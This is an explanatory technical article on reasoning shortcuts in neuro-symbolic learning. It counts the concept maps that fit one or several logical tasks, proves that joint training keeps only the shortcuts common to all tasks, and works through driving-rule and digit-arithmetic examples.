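# Training one concept extractor on several logical tasks to remove reasoning shortcuts

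## What is a reasoning shortcut, and why does one set of rules leave room for it?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. In a common design, a neural network called the concept extractor maps an input, such as a photograph, to concepts, which are discrete properties like the value of a handwritten digit or the presence of a pedestrian. A fixed set of logical rules, the knowledge base (K), then links the concepts to a label, which is the model's final answer. Engineers like this design because the answers follow the rules and a person can look up which concepts led to an answer. They can also reuse the concept extractor with different rules.

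Annotating every concept in every image is expensive, so developers normally train the network using only inputs and their correct labels. The training loss depends only on whether the rules derive the right label from the concepts the network outputs. It doesn't require the symbol "pedestrian" to correspond to pedestrians in the image. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network learns wrong concepts from which the rules still derive the right label on every training input. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, connect this failure to the older symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to stand for things in the world. Researchers had encountered shortcuts by 2018, but a formal theory took several more years.

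### The driving rule

Much of that theory comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), which illustrates it with a self-driving car. In a simplified version with two concepts, the concept extractor takes a dashcam image and outputs whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. The knowledge base holds one rule: the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

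| Red light | Pedestrian | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go |
| 0 | 1 | stop |
| 1 | 0 | stop |
| 1 | 1 | stop |

Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian, and "pedestrian" whenever it sees a red light. The label is still right in all four rows. Since the loss depends only on the labels, this network has the same loss as one with the correct concepts, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching the car stop and go.

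Two functions make this precise. The label function β sends a concept vector to the label that the knowledge base assigns to it, so β(0, 0) is "go" and the other three vectors give "stop". The concept map α sends the true concept vector g of an input to the vector that the network outputs for it. The intended α is the identity, which leaves every vector as it is. A network fits the training data when

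β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support,

where the support is the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data. In words, the concepts may be wrong as long as they lead to the same label as the true ones. A reasoning shortcut is any α other than the identity that meets this condition. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the name "confusion set" for the concept vectors that such maps can reach from a given one. Under the driving rule, the three "stop" vectors form one confusion set and the "go" vector sits alone in another.

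Analyzing concept vectors instead of images requires two assumptions. Each image must determine its concepts, so that a photograph either contains a pedestrian or does not, and the concepts must determine the label. When both hold, every network that assigns a single concept vector to each image, and the same vector to all images with the same true concepts, corresponds to exactly one map α. The analysis can then ignore pixels, and there are finitely many possible wrong solutions.

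### Counting the maps that fit

The counting theorem of Marconato and colleagues gives the number of deterministic solutions, meaning those in which the network puts all its probability on one concept vector per input. It equals the number of concept maps that the extractor can realise and that satisfy the condition on the whole support. The identity map always satisfies the condition, and every other map that does is a shortcut.

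For a whole-input extractor, a network that sees the entire input and may output any concept vector for it, the total has a simple closed form, provided the support is full (every possible concept vector occurs in training). Let n_y be the number of concept vectors with label y. Each of these vectors has to go to some vector with the same label, which leaves n_y choices, and the choice for one vector does not restrict the choice for another. So the vectors with label y contribute n_y multiplied by itself n_y times, and

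number of fitting maps = the product, over all labels y, of n_y to the power n_y.

Under the driving rule, one vector has the label "go" and three have the label "stop", so 1 × 3³ = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps fit the labels. One of the 27 is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Six of the 27, including the identity, only permute the three "stop" vectors. The other 21 merge at least two of them, so the network assigns the same concepts to scenes whose true concepts differ. One of these maps turns every "stop" vector into "red light, no pedestrian", so the network never detects a pedestrian.

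These numbers grow fast. A label shared by M concept vectors multiplies the count by M to the power M. The parity of three bits (is the number of ones odd?) has two labels with four vectors each, so it admits 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a rule that allows no shortcuts. It has two binary concepts and the label Y = 2C₁ + C₂, so each of the four concept vectors has its own label and only the identity map fits. For a whole-input extractor with full support, the count is one only when every concept vector has its own label. Most useful rules don't meet this condition, because their purpose is to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

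### The count does not depend on the reasoning method

Neuro-symbolic systems differ in how they make logical rules usable in gradient-based training, and three model families recur in research on shortcuts.

DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all concept vectors that yield that label under the rules. If the network assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, independently, then "stop" has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training increases the probability of the correct label.

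The Semantic Loss is a penalty added to the ordinary training loss of a network that predicts both concepts and labels. It grows with the probability that the network assigns to concept vectors that, under the rules, are inconsistent with the correct label. The network doesn't use the rules after training.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic operations. Training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label together satisfy the rules.

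All three families have the same deterministic shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023. If a network commits to one concept vector per input, and the rules always derive the correct label from that vector, then DeepProbLog gives the correct label probability 1, the Semantic Loss is zero, and the fuzzy degree of satisfaction is 1. Each training objective is at its best possible value, whether or not the concept vector is the true one. Switching from one family to another therefore leaves all 26 driving shortcuts in place.

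The families do differ in how they treat mixtures of solutions. In DeepProbLog and under the Semantic Loss, a mixture of two fitting maps also fits if the extractor can express it, so two deterministic solutions can give rise to infinitely many mixtures. Logic Tensor Networks can penalise these mixtures. With their default "or", a network that gives 0.5 to "red light" and 0.5 to "pedestrian" satisfies "red light or pedestrian" only to degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which pushes it towards one definite reading, though that reading may still be wrong.

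### Symmetry, and shortcuts without it

Exchanging red lights and pedestrians leaves every label unchanged because the truth table for "or" stays the same when its two input columns are swapped. A relabelling of concepts that leaves every label unchanged is a concept symmetry, and every concept symmetry other than the identity is a shortcut.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the constraints. In its smallest example, a network has to recognise the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is trained on two facts: the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. Even if each digit must get a different value, eight assignments satisfy both facts. One of them is correct, and another swaps 1 and 2 but gets 0 and 3 right.

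Symmetry in a rule is the easiest source of shortcuts to spot, but not the only one. The 21 driving maps that merge concept vectors are not relabellings, because they lose information that renaming the outputs cannot restore. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. A network receives three images of digits, and the only requirement is that its first two predicted values add up to the third. A network that predicts 0 for every image meets this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0.

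Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, formally distinguishes reasoning shortcuts from value symmetries and shows that a problem with no symmetry can still have several solutions. Xu also trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits and observed 94 shortcuts, about 70% of which symmetries explained. All 94 occurred where the label was a product equal to zero, because when one factor is 0, the label gives no information about the other. Checking the rules for symmetries is therefore a useful first step, but finding none doesn't prove that a task is free of shortcuts.

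### Why more data under the same rule does not help

Under the driving rule with full support, more training images would not expose a shortcut. Each new dashcam image has one of the four concept vectors in the table, and all 26 shortcuts already give the right label for all four. In ordinary supervised learning, a model that misidentifies pedestrians would eventually get a training example wrong, but here no such example exists. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes the wrong assignment as logically indistinguishable from the correct one under label supervision alone, and adds that standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for escaping it.

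Training could in principle favour the intended concepts over these solutions, so Marconato and colleagues tested what networks learn in practice. They used two tasks, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The training data for both covered every combination of concepts. For each model family, they trained networks until 30 had reached near-optimal likelihood on the labels, then examined the concepts those networks had learned. On parity, every network in every family had learned a shortcut. On the sum, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks had done so, along with 82.9% of those trained with the Semantic Loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks. Both are toy problems, on which one would expect exhaustive data to prevent shortcuts if it did so anywhere.

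More data can help only while the training set is missing some combinations of concepts. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network's output for that combination is unconstrained, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 maps fit instead of 27. Adding images of that combination brings the number back to 27. Lowering it further requires changing the rules, the extractor or the training signal.

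### Extractors that see one object at a time

The theorem counts only maps that the extractor can realise, so a more limited extractor leaves fewer shortcuts. A per-object extractor applies one network to each object separately. When the task is to sum two digits, an extractor that takes the whole input can output the digits in reverse order, or output (3, 5) for an image of two fours. A per-object extractor can do neither, because it gives a four the same label wherever it appears.

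If two bits are labelled with their exclusive or (1 when the bits differ), a whole-input extractor has 2² × 2² = 16 fitting maps. A per-object extractor has two, the identity and the map that flips every bit. If the label is the sum of the bits, a whole-input extractor has four fitting maps and a per-object extractor has only the identity, so processing each object separately removes every shortcut. When Marconato and colleagues repeated the experiment on parity and digit sums with extractors that read each concept separately, the share of networks with a shortcut fell to zero on both tasks and in all three families.

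Driving is harder because the scene first has to be divided into objects, usually with a separate object detector that makes its own errors. Dividing the scene also doesn't remove the symmetry of the "or". Suppose the extractor receives one cropped object at a time and classifies it as a red light, a pedestrian or something else. It has to keep "something else" apart from the two hazards, but it can still label each hazard as either a red light or a pedestrian. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 fitting maps, compared with 27 for the whole-input extractor, and three of the four are shortcuts.

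Per-object extractors also depend more visibly on the support. The overview by Marconato and colleagues considers a training set with just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both right. This is one of 60 readings of the four digits that do (six ways to make 5, times ten ways to make 9). Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The first means a five must be read as 5, the sum of 9 then fixes the four, and 3 + 5 = 8 fixes the three and through it the two. The rule of addition is unchanged, and the new combinations rule out the wrong readings only because the extractor has to read each digit the same way in every sum.

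### What goes wrong when the concepts are wrong

A shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants correct labels under the original rule. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a model with a shortcut can still be as accurate on labels, and a model that enforces its rules still enforces them. But the shortcut undermines the uses that set neuro-symbolic models apart from ordinary networks.

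When a pedestrian steps into the road, the car with exchanged concepts stops, but its explanation is a red light that is not there. The failure is harder to see in formal verification, which uses automated reasoning to prove that a system has some property. A verifier may prove that the car stops whenever the pedestrian concept is active. The proof is valid, but it gives no assurance about real pedestrians if the concept is inactive in front of them. Marra and colleagues point out that, in general, such guarantees cover what the user wanted only if the model's computations match the intended meaning of the symbols.

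The fault can also affect later training. If developers add a rule about stop signs and continue training, the network may include stop signs in its already corrupted concept of a red light, since detecting a red light also makes the car stop.

A reasoning shortcut fails most clearly when the rules change. Suppose engineers move the concept extractor into an autonomous ambulance, which in an emergency may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. A person is on the road and there is no red light, so the true vector is (0, 1). The network outputs (1, 0), and the ambulance drives on because the rules permit crossing a red light. The new rule exposes the error because it treats red lights and pedestrians differently, while the old rule left them interchangeable. If the network had trained under both rules from the start, this map would have produced wrong labels during training,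 which is why several tasks together leave fewer shortcuts than one.

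## Why do only the shortcuts common to all tasks survive joint training?

Suppose the engineers had trained the concept extractor on the car's and the ambulance's rules together from the start. Each dashcam image would carry two labels, one for what an ordinary car should do and one for what an ambulance on an emergency call should do. The network would extract the concepts once, each knowledge base would derive its own label from them, and this joint training would minimise the sum of the two losses. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, gave the general idea its standard form, training networks with several outputs on one shared hidden layer and arguing that the extra training signals make a learner prefer hypotheses that explain more than one task. Others had already built networks with several outputs, but Caruana showed that the extra tasks could improve the main one, for instance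 by cutting the steering error on a simulated road by roughly 15 to 30%.

When fixed logical rules link the concepts to the labels, the effect of an extra task can be calculated exactly. The ambulance must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian, so the two rules give these labels:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Car | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | go |
| 0 | 1 | stop | stop |
| 1 | 0 | stop | go |
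| 1 | 1 | stop | stop |

For a whole-input extractor, 27 concept maps fit the car's rule alone. The ambulance's rule has two concept vectors under each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit it alone. A map that fits both rules must preserve the pair of labels in each row. The pairs "go, go" and "stop, go" each occur once, and only the two rows with a pedestrian share a pair, so 1 × 1 × 2² = 4 maps remain.

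The four do not include the shortcut that swaps red lights and pedestrians, because the ambulance's rule exposes it. The three remaining shortcuts all detect pedestrians correctly. They make mistakes about red lights only when a pedestrian is present, and in that case a red light makes no difference to what either vehicle should do.

### The proposition

Marconato and colleagues proved the general result in 2023, as Proposition 4 of their paper. Take T tasks that refer to the same concepts and share one concept extractor, and let β₁, …, β_T be their label functions. Every deterministic optimum of the joint loss is then a deterministic optimum of a single task, whose knowledge base is the conjunction of all T knowledge bases. The number of these optima is the number of concept maps α that the extractor can realise and that satisfy

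β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every g in the support and every task t.

The conjunction is the knowledge base that asserts all the rules at once, each about its own label. It is equivalent to a single task whose label has T parts, so that a concept vector g receives the label (β₁(g), …, β_T(g)). The last two columns of the driving table form such a label, and applying the single-task formula to it gave the count of four.

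### The proof

For an input x with correct labels y₁, …, y_T, joint training maximises the sum

log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_T | x),

where p(y_t | x) is the probability that the model, using the rules of task t, gives to the correct label. The argument has four steps.

1. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. Each term is therefore at most 0 on every input, and so is each task's average over the data. The sum over tasks cannot exceed 0 either.

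2. The identity map reaches 0 on every task. If the network outputs the true concepts, each knowledge base derives the correct label with probability 1, and log 1 = 0. The maximum of the sum is therefore exactly 0.

3. Numbers that are all at most 0 add up to 0 only if each of them is 0. A map that maximises the sum must therefore reach the maximum on every task separately. One that fits nine tasks perfectly and fails the tenth is not optimal.

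4. By the counting theorem for a single task, a deterministic map reaches 0 on task t exactly when β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every g in the support. Requiring this for every t gives the condition in the proposition, which is also the condition for fitting the conjunction.

Step 2 is the main step of the argument. One map, the identity, is best for every task at once, so a compromise that is worse for some task can't minimize the total loss. When an ordinary network learns several tasks, they can conflict, and the lowest total loss may be a compromise that is best for none of them. The set of optima doesn't depend on the tasks' relative weights, for the same reason. Counting the ambulance's loss five times, or averaging the losses as the 2023 paper does, leaves the optima unchanged, although it may change how easily training finds them.

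The proposition says that joint training and training on the conjunction have the same optima, but the two losses can differ elsewhere. Take an image with a red light and no pedestrian, for which the car should stop and the ambulance should go. Suppose the network rules out a red light and gives a pedestrian probability 0.5. Half of its probability is then on (0, 1), which gives the right label for the car and the wrong one for the ambulance. The other half is on (0, 0), which does the reverse. Each task's label has probability 0.5, so the joint log-likelihood is log 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −1.39. But neither concept vector gives both labels correctly, so the conjunction assigns the pair of labels probability 0, and its log-likelihood is minus infinity. Summing separate losses therefore penalizes a partly trained network less.

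### Added tasks can only remove shortcuts

Write S_t for the set of maps that fit task t. The proposition amounts to the statement that the maps that fit all tasks are the intersection

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_T.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, derive the same property by treating each task as a constraint satisfaction problem whose unknowns are the concept values the network assigns to each kind of object. If two tasks each have several solutions, a network that must satisfy both can use only the solutions they share. He and Li call a task learnable when minimising its label error on enough data also reduces the concept error. They show that, for extractors that treat each kind of object consistently, a task is learnable exactly when it has a unique solution. Two tasks that are unlearnable separately can therefore be learnable together if they share only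 one solution.

Adding a task can never create a new shortcut, because intersecting a set with another one cannot enlarge it. Adding the tasks in a different order gives the same final set. This set is never empty, since the identity belongs to every S_t.

But an added task may not remove any shortcuts. Suppose the second task is to predict whether the car's brake lights should come on, which they do exactly when the car stops. Any map that preserves the car's label also preserves the brake-light label, so all 27 maps survive. Collecting the new labels would cost money and leave the concepts as ambiguous as before.

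The number of shortcuts that survive joint training therefore depends on how much the tasks' sets of fitting maps overlap, and counting the shortcuts in each task alone is a poor way to predict it. Two tasks with large sets may have only the identity in common. The brake-light task has 27 fitting maps and removes none of the car's, while the ambulance task has 16 and removes 23 of the car's.

### What the proof assumes

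The proof relies on five assumptions, each of which supports a particular step.

1. The input determines its concepts, as the single-task count already required. In the 2023 paper this assumption takes the form of an invertible function that produces each image from its concepts and from features of style, such as handwriting, so that the concepts can always be recovered from the image.

2. The concepts determine the label of each task. If a rule left some labels open, even a network with the true concepts could not give them probability 1, and the maximum for that task would lie below 0.

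3. The rules are correct. Step 2 needs the identity to fit every task, and a wrong rule in any one knowledge base can break this. He and Li assume that the constraints have at least one solution. Takemura and colleagues assume that the intended map satisfies all of them, and their checking algorithm reports an error when it does not.

4. The tasks share one extractor, which is able to represent the identity. The same α has to appear in every task's condition. If each task had its own network, each network could settle on its own shortcut, and nothing would force them to agree.

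5. Training reaches the optimum. The proposition describes maps with the best possible loss and gives no bound on the concept errors of a network that stops short of it.

In the published proof, every input also has all T labels, but the intersection property doesn't depend on this. If the car's labels and the ambulance's labels come from different sets of images, each task's condition applies to its own support, and steps 1 to 3 still hold. The strength of the conditions does change, because a task removes only the maps that lead to wrong labels on concept vectors in its own data.

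### Mixtures of maps

A proof about deterministic maps would be of limited use if joint training left mixtures of discarded shortcuts in place.

For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues proved that when the first two assumptions hold, every optimal solution of a single task is a weighted average of deterministic optima. Joint training has the same optima as a single task with the conjoined rules, so its optimal mixtures contain only maps that fit every task. A label reaches probability 1 only if every concept vector with nonzero probability yields that label, so with two tasks, every such vector must yield both correct labels.

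For an image with a pedestrian and no red light, a network trained only on the car's rule could put half its probability on the true vector (0, 1) and half on (1, 0), because both mean "stop". Under the ambulance's rule, (1, 0) means "go", so the probability of the correct label falls to 0.5 and its log-likelihood to about −0.69. The mixture is then no longer optimal.

Splitting probability between (0, 1) and (1, 1) carries no such penalty, since both vectors mean "stop" for both vehicles. When a pedestrian is present, the network can therefore give a red light any probability. The four surviving maps have infinitely many optimal mixtures, which differ only in this probability because the two rules leave nothing else undetermined.

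Some networks cannot represent every optimal mixture. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss usually have the network predict each concept independently of the others. Such a network cannot split its probability evenly between only (0, 1) and (1, 0). It would have to give each concept probability 0.5, which also puts 0.25 on (0, 0), so the car would stop with probability only 0.75. The network can split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 1), because only the red light is uncertain. Independent predictions therefore exclude some mixtures even under one rule, but not the ones that survive both rules here.

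If the identity is the only deterministic map left, no mixtures remain either, because there is no other map to mix it with. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) had already noted this for DeepProbLog in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports a theorem that extends it to any model with a property called extremality. When such a model mixes two concept vectors that yield different labels, its most probable label must be less certain than it would be under the better of the two vectors alone. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss have this property, and so do Logic Tensor Networks if their fuzzy "and" and "or" come from the standard families. For all three, a developer can find out whether a set of tasks removes every shortcut by checking only the deterministic maps.

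### Sums and products, worked by hand

Marconato and colleagues illustrate joint training with a small data set of handwritten digits. It contains three pairs of digits, 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. One task is to predict the sum of each pair and the other is to predict the product. The network is a per-object extractor, so α(0) can stand for the value it assigns to an image of a zero in any pair. Each task then gives three equations:

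| Pair | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | α(0) + α(1) = 1 | α(0) × α(1) = 0 |
| 0 and 2 | α(0) + α(2) = 2 | α(0) × α(2) = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | α(1) + α(3) = 4 | α(1) × α(3) = 3 |

The network has ten outputs, one for each value from 0 to 9, so without any constraint from the labels it can assign values to the four digits in 10⁴ = 10,000 ways.

Two of the 10,000 maps fit the sums alone. Two values that add up to 1 must be 0 and 1 in some order, so α(0) is either 0 or 1. If α(0) = 0, the equations give α(1) = 1, α(2) = 2 and α(3) = 3, which is the identity. If α(0) = 1, they give α(1) = 0, α(2) = 1 and α(3) = 4. This second map gets every sum right but gives the wrong value for all four digits, and it maps both 0 and 2 to 1.

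With the products alone, α(1) and α(3) must be 1 and 3 in either order, because only 1 × 3 gives 3. The product for the pair 0 and 1 is zero and α(1) is not, so α(0) = 0. The product for 0 and 2 is then zero for any α(2). There are two choices for the order of 1 and 3 and ten for α(2), so 2 × 10 = 20 maps fit the products.

Marconato and colleagues give the count for products as 2 × 4, which assumes that α(2) can take only the four values that occur as digits in the data. This is inconsistent with their count for sums, which includes a shortcut that maps 3 to 4, a value outside those four. If 4 were unavailable, sums alone would leave only the identity. With all ten values that the network can output, the counts are 2 for sums and 20 for products.

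Only the identity map fits both tasks, because products require α(0) = 0 and no other map with α(0) = 0 fits the sums. The addition shortcut fails on products because it turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 3 into 0 × 4 = 0. All 19 multiplication shortcuts fail on sums because those that read a one as 3 get 0 + 1 wrong and those that misread a two get 0 + 2 wrong. The two tasks together identify the four digits, which neither does alone, and trained networks learned the correct reading in practice. The digits 4 to 9 never appear in training, so nothing constrains how the network reads them.

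The sum and product of a pair together determine which two numbers it contains, but not their order, since swapping the numbers changes neither result. In this data set, the overlap between pairs settles the order. The labels show that one pair has the values 0 and 1 and another has 0 and 2. The digit that the two pairs share must have the value they share, which is 0, and the remaining digits follow.

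Without such an overlap, shortcuts survive. One example in the overview by Marconato and colleagues uses sums and products on a training set with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). A per-object extractor can swap 4 and 5 everywhere, since the sum is still 9 and the product still 20, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way. Four maps therefore fit both tasks, compared with 60 for the sums alone. The overview incorrectly concludes that only the identity fits both.

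Which shortcuts survive also depends on the extractor, because the intersection contains only maps that the extractor can realise. An extractor that processes both digits together could read the same digit differently in different pairs. On the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, it could fit the sums in 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 ways and the products in 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 ways. Eight ways fit both, because the network can output each pair in the right order or in reverse.

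## When do the tasks together leave only the intended concepts?

A third task that reveals the order of the two digits would leave only the correct one of those eight maps. For a whole-input extractor, a simple test shows whether a set of tasks settles everything. For each concept vector g, write down the list of labels that the tasks give it:

L(g) = (β₁(g), …, β_T(g)).

When every task has full support, meaning that its training data contain every possible concept vector, the identity is the only map that survives joint training if and only if no two concept vectors have the same list.

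If two vectors g and h share a list of labels, the map that sends g to h and leaves every other vector alone gives the right label on every task, so a shortcut survives. If all the lists differ, no shortcut survives, because a map that gives the right labels must send each g to a vector with the same list, and only g itself has that list.

As with single labels, the number of fitting maps is the product of n_L^(n_L) over all lists L, where n_L is the number of concept vectors that share list L.

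A useful rule rarely passes this test alone, because it usually has fewer labels than there are concept vectors. Adding tasks helps because the number of possible label lists is the product of the number of labels in each task. Ten binary concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vectors, so telling them all apart takes at least ten yes/no tasks, and ten are enough only if every vector gives a different list of answers.

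For a single extra task to leave only the intended concepts, it must give different labels to all the concept vectors that share a list of labels under the existing tasks. If m vectors share a list, the new task needs m different labels for them. A yes/no task can therefore be enough only if no list is shared by more than two vectors.

### Combining the driving rules

The counts in this example come from applying the formula here, not from a published paper. Take the car's rule and the ambulance's rule, and add an alarm that must sound exactly when a red light and a pedestrian are both present. The three tasks give these labels:

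| Red light | Pedestrian | Either present (car stops) | Both present (alarm) | Pedestrian present (ambulance stops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The rows with identical labels determine how many maps fit each combination:

| Tasks | Vectors that share a list | Fitting maps |
|---|---|---|
| Either | (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 27 |
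| Both | (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 27 |
| Pedestrian | (0, 0) with (1, 0); (0, 1) with (1, 1) | 16 |
| Either, both | (0, 1) with (1, 0) | 4 |
| Either, pedestrian | (0, 1) with (1, 1) | 4 |
| Both, pedestrian | (0, 0) with (1, 0) | 4 |
| All three | none | 1 |

Adding the alarm to the car's rule removes 23 maps but keeps the full swap of red lights and pedestrians. "Either" and "both" are symmetric in the two hazards, so swapping the hazards changes no label. Adding more symmetric tasks, such as predicting the number of hazards or whether exactly one is present, would not rule out this swap.

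Adding the ambulance's rule instead leaves the four maps found earlier, which can be wrong only about whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present. The alarm's rule removes this error, because when a pedestrian is present the alarm sounds only if there is also a red light. With all three rules, every concept vector has its own list, so only the identity map fits.

No pair of these rules is enough. Adding a single yes/no task to the car's rule isn't enough either, because the car's rule labels three vectors "stop" and a yes/no task can't give all three different answers. Two yes/no tasks can suffice if neither is the car's rule. For example, "is exactly one hazard present?" and "is a pedestrian present?" each split the four vectors evenly, and together they give each vector a different combination of answers.

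### Two digits

When a whole-input extractor reads two digits, there are 100 concept vectors and 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ maps. Suppose the first task is to predict the sum. One pair of digits adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and so on up to ten pairs for 9, after which the numbers fall back to one pair for 18. The formula gives

(1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸

fitting maps.

Adding the product as a second task greatly reduces this count. The sum s and product p determine which digits are present, because the digits are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, but they don't determine the order. Each of the ten pairs of equal digits has labels that no other vector shares. The other 90 vectors form 45 groups of two with the same labels, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3). The count is therefore (2²)⁴⁵ = 2⁹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷. The network can swap left and right for all pairs or only for some, for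 example swapping 3 and 5 while keeping 2 and 7 in order.

A third task, "is the first digit larger?", separates the two vectors in each of the 45 groups. All 100 lists then differ, and one map remains.

The comparison is powerful only when combined with the product. Added to the sums alone, it leaves about 3.3 × 10⁴⁹ maps, since (9, 0), (8, 1), (7, 2), (6, 3) and (5, 4) all have the sum 9 and a larger first digit. A task that predicts the first digit minus the second would make both the product and the comparison unnecessary, because the sum and difference determine each digit. Adding them and halving the result gives the first digit.

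### Why a per-object extractor needs far less

A per-object extractor assigns one value to each of the ten digits, which leaves 10¹⁰ possible maps instead of 10²⁰⁰. Equal digits get the same value, so if a training example shows two threes with the sum 6, then 2v = 6 and the value v must be 3. With full support, every digit appears in such a pair, so the sum alone fixes all ten values. The pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) can have the same label list without creating a shortcut, because this extractor cannot swap left and right.

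The argument uses only the pairs of equal digits, so only those ten pairs need different lists of labels, rather than all 100. Products also meet this condition, since the squares of the digits 0 to 9 are all different. The exclusive or of two bits does not, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

Without equal pairs in the training data, the extra tasks matter again. The overview by Marconato and colleagues returns to its small training set with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) and adds the comparison task to the sum task. Under one surviving shortcut, the network reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. There are five ways to make 9 without a larger first digit and three ways to make 5 with a larger first digit, so 15 readings of the four digits survive, compared with 60 for sums alone. Training on sums and products leaves four readings, and adding the comparison leaves only the correct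 one.

### The symmetries of several tasks

A different way to describe the surviving maps starts from concept symmetries. With full support, the one-to-one shortcuts and the identity together form a group. This means that carrying out one of these maps after another gives a map in the same set, and that undoing one does too. The reason is that each map preserves the label list of every concept vector. If α and α′ both do so, then

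L(α(α′(g))) = L(α′(g)) = L(g).

The first equality needs α to preserve the list of α′(g), which full support guarantees because α′(g) is itself in the training data.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* builds on this group structure and identifies each confusion set with an orbit, the set of all concept vectors that the group's maps can reach from a given vector. For a whole-input extractor, an orbit contains exactly the vectors that share a label list. For any two vectors in an orbit, the group has a map that swaps them and leaves all other vectors unchanged.

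Joint training leaves only the relabellings that belong to every task's group. The car's group has 3! = 6 relabellings, since its rule allows any rearrangement of the three "stop" vectors. The alarm's group also has six, and the ambulance's has four. The size of the groups' intersection must divide the size of each group, so the sizes 6 and 4 alone show that at most two relabellings can remain for the car and the ambulance. Two do remain, the identity and the exchange of (0, 1) with (1, 1). The alarm's group does not contain that exchange, so adding the alarm leaves only the identity.

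Most shortcuts merge concepts instead of relabelling them, but a trivial symmetry group, one that contains only the identity, rules out both kinds when the training data include every combination of concept values (full support). If a fitting map sends g and h to the same vector, then g and h have the same label list, so exchanging them is a symmetry. A similar argument works for per-object extractors. If the network maps two digit values to the same concept and still gets every label right, replacing one value with the other in any example cannot change the true labels, so exchanging the two values is also a symmetry.

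### Why ruling out swaps is not enough

The obvious way to look for symmetries is to exchange two values and check whether any label changes. Takemura and colleagues studied what this check can establish. They consider only one-to-one readings, in which all images of the same kind get the same value and different kinds get different values. They call a set of constraints discriminative if exchanging two values never turns one valid reading into another. If only the intended reading is valid, the constraints must be discriminative, because there is no other valid reading for an exchange to produce. But discriminative constraints can still allow unintended readings.

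Their counterexample has three kinds of image, showing 0, 1 and 2, and arithmetic modulo 3, in which 2 + 1 = 0. Write α(0), α(1) and α(2) for the values the network assigns. There are two constraints:

α(1) = α(0) + 1 (modulo 3), and α(2) = α(1) + 1 (modulo 3).

The choice of α(0) fixes the other two values, which gives three valid readings:

| α(0) | α(1) | α(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
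| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a rotation of the one above it. Exchanging two values in any row breaks a constraint. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 in the top row gives (1, 0, 2), but the successor of 1 should be 2. A developer who tests every exchange would find no shortcuts, although two exist.

The constraints also connect the three kinds of image in the rotation example, so one additional fact, such as the value of images of 0, identifies all three values. Takemura and colleagues contrast this connection with the four-digit example in which 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do 1 and 2. The two pairs there share no constraint, so each can be rearranged while the other stays the same. Fixing the value of 1 leaves two of the eight readings (the paper's introduction mistakenly says four), and removing the last shortcut requires a fact about the other pair.

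Rotations can also occur when the constraints are not sparse. A per-object extractor that learns from the last digit of the sum of two digits, and sees all 100 pairs, can shift every value by 5, wrapping around after 9. The two shifts add up to 10, so the last digit doesn't change. For example, the extractor reads 7 and 8 as 2 and 3, and both pairs give the last digit 5. Swapping just two values doesn't work here either. The shift is the only shortcut, and a second task that breaks it, such as "is the first digit at least 5?", removes it.

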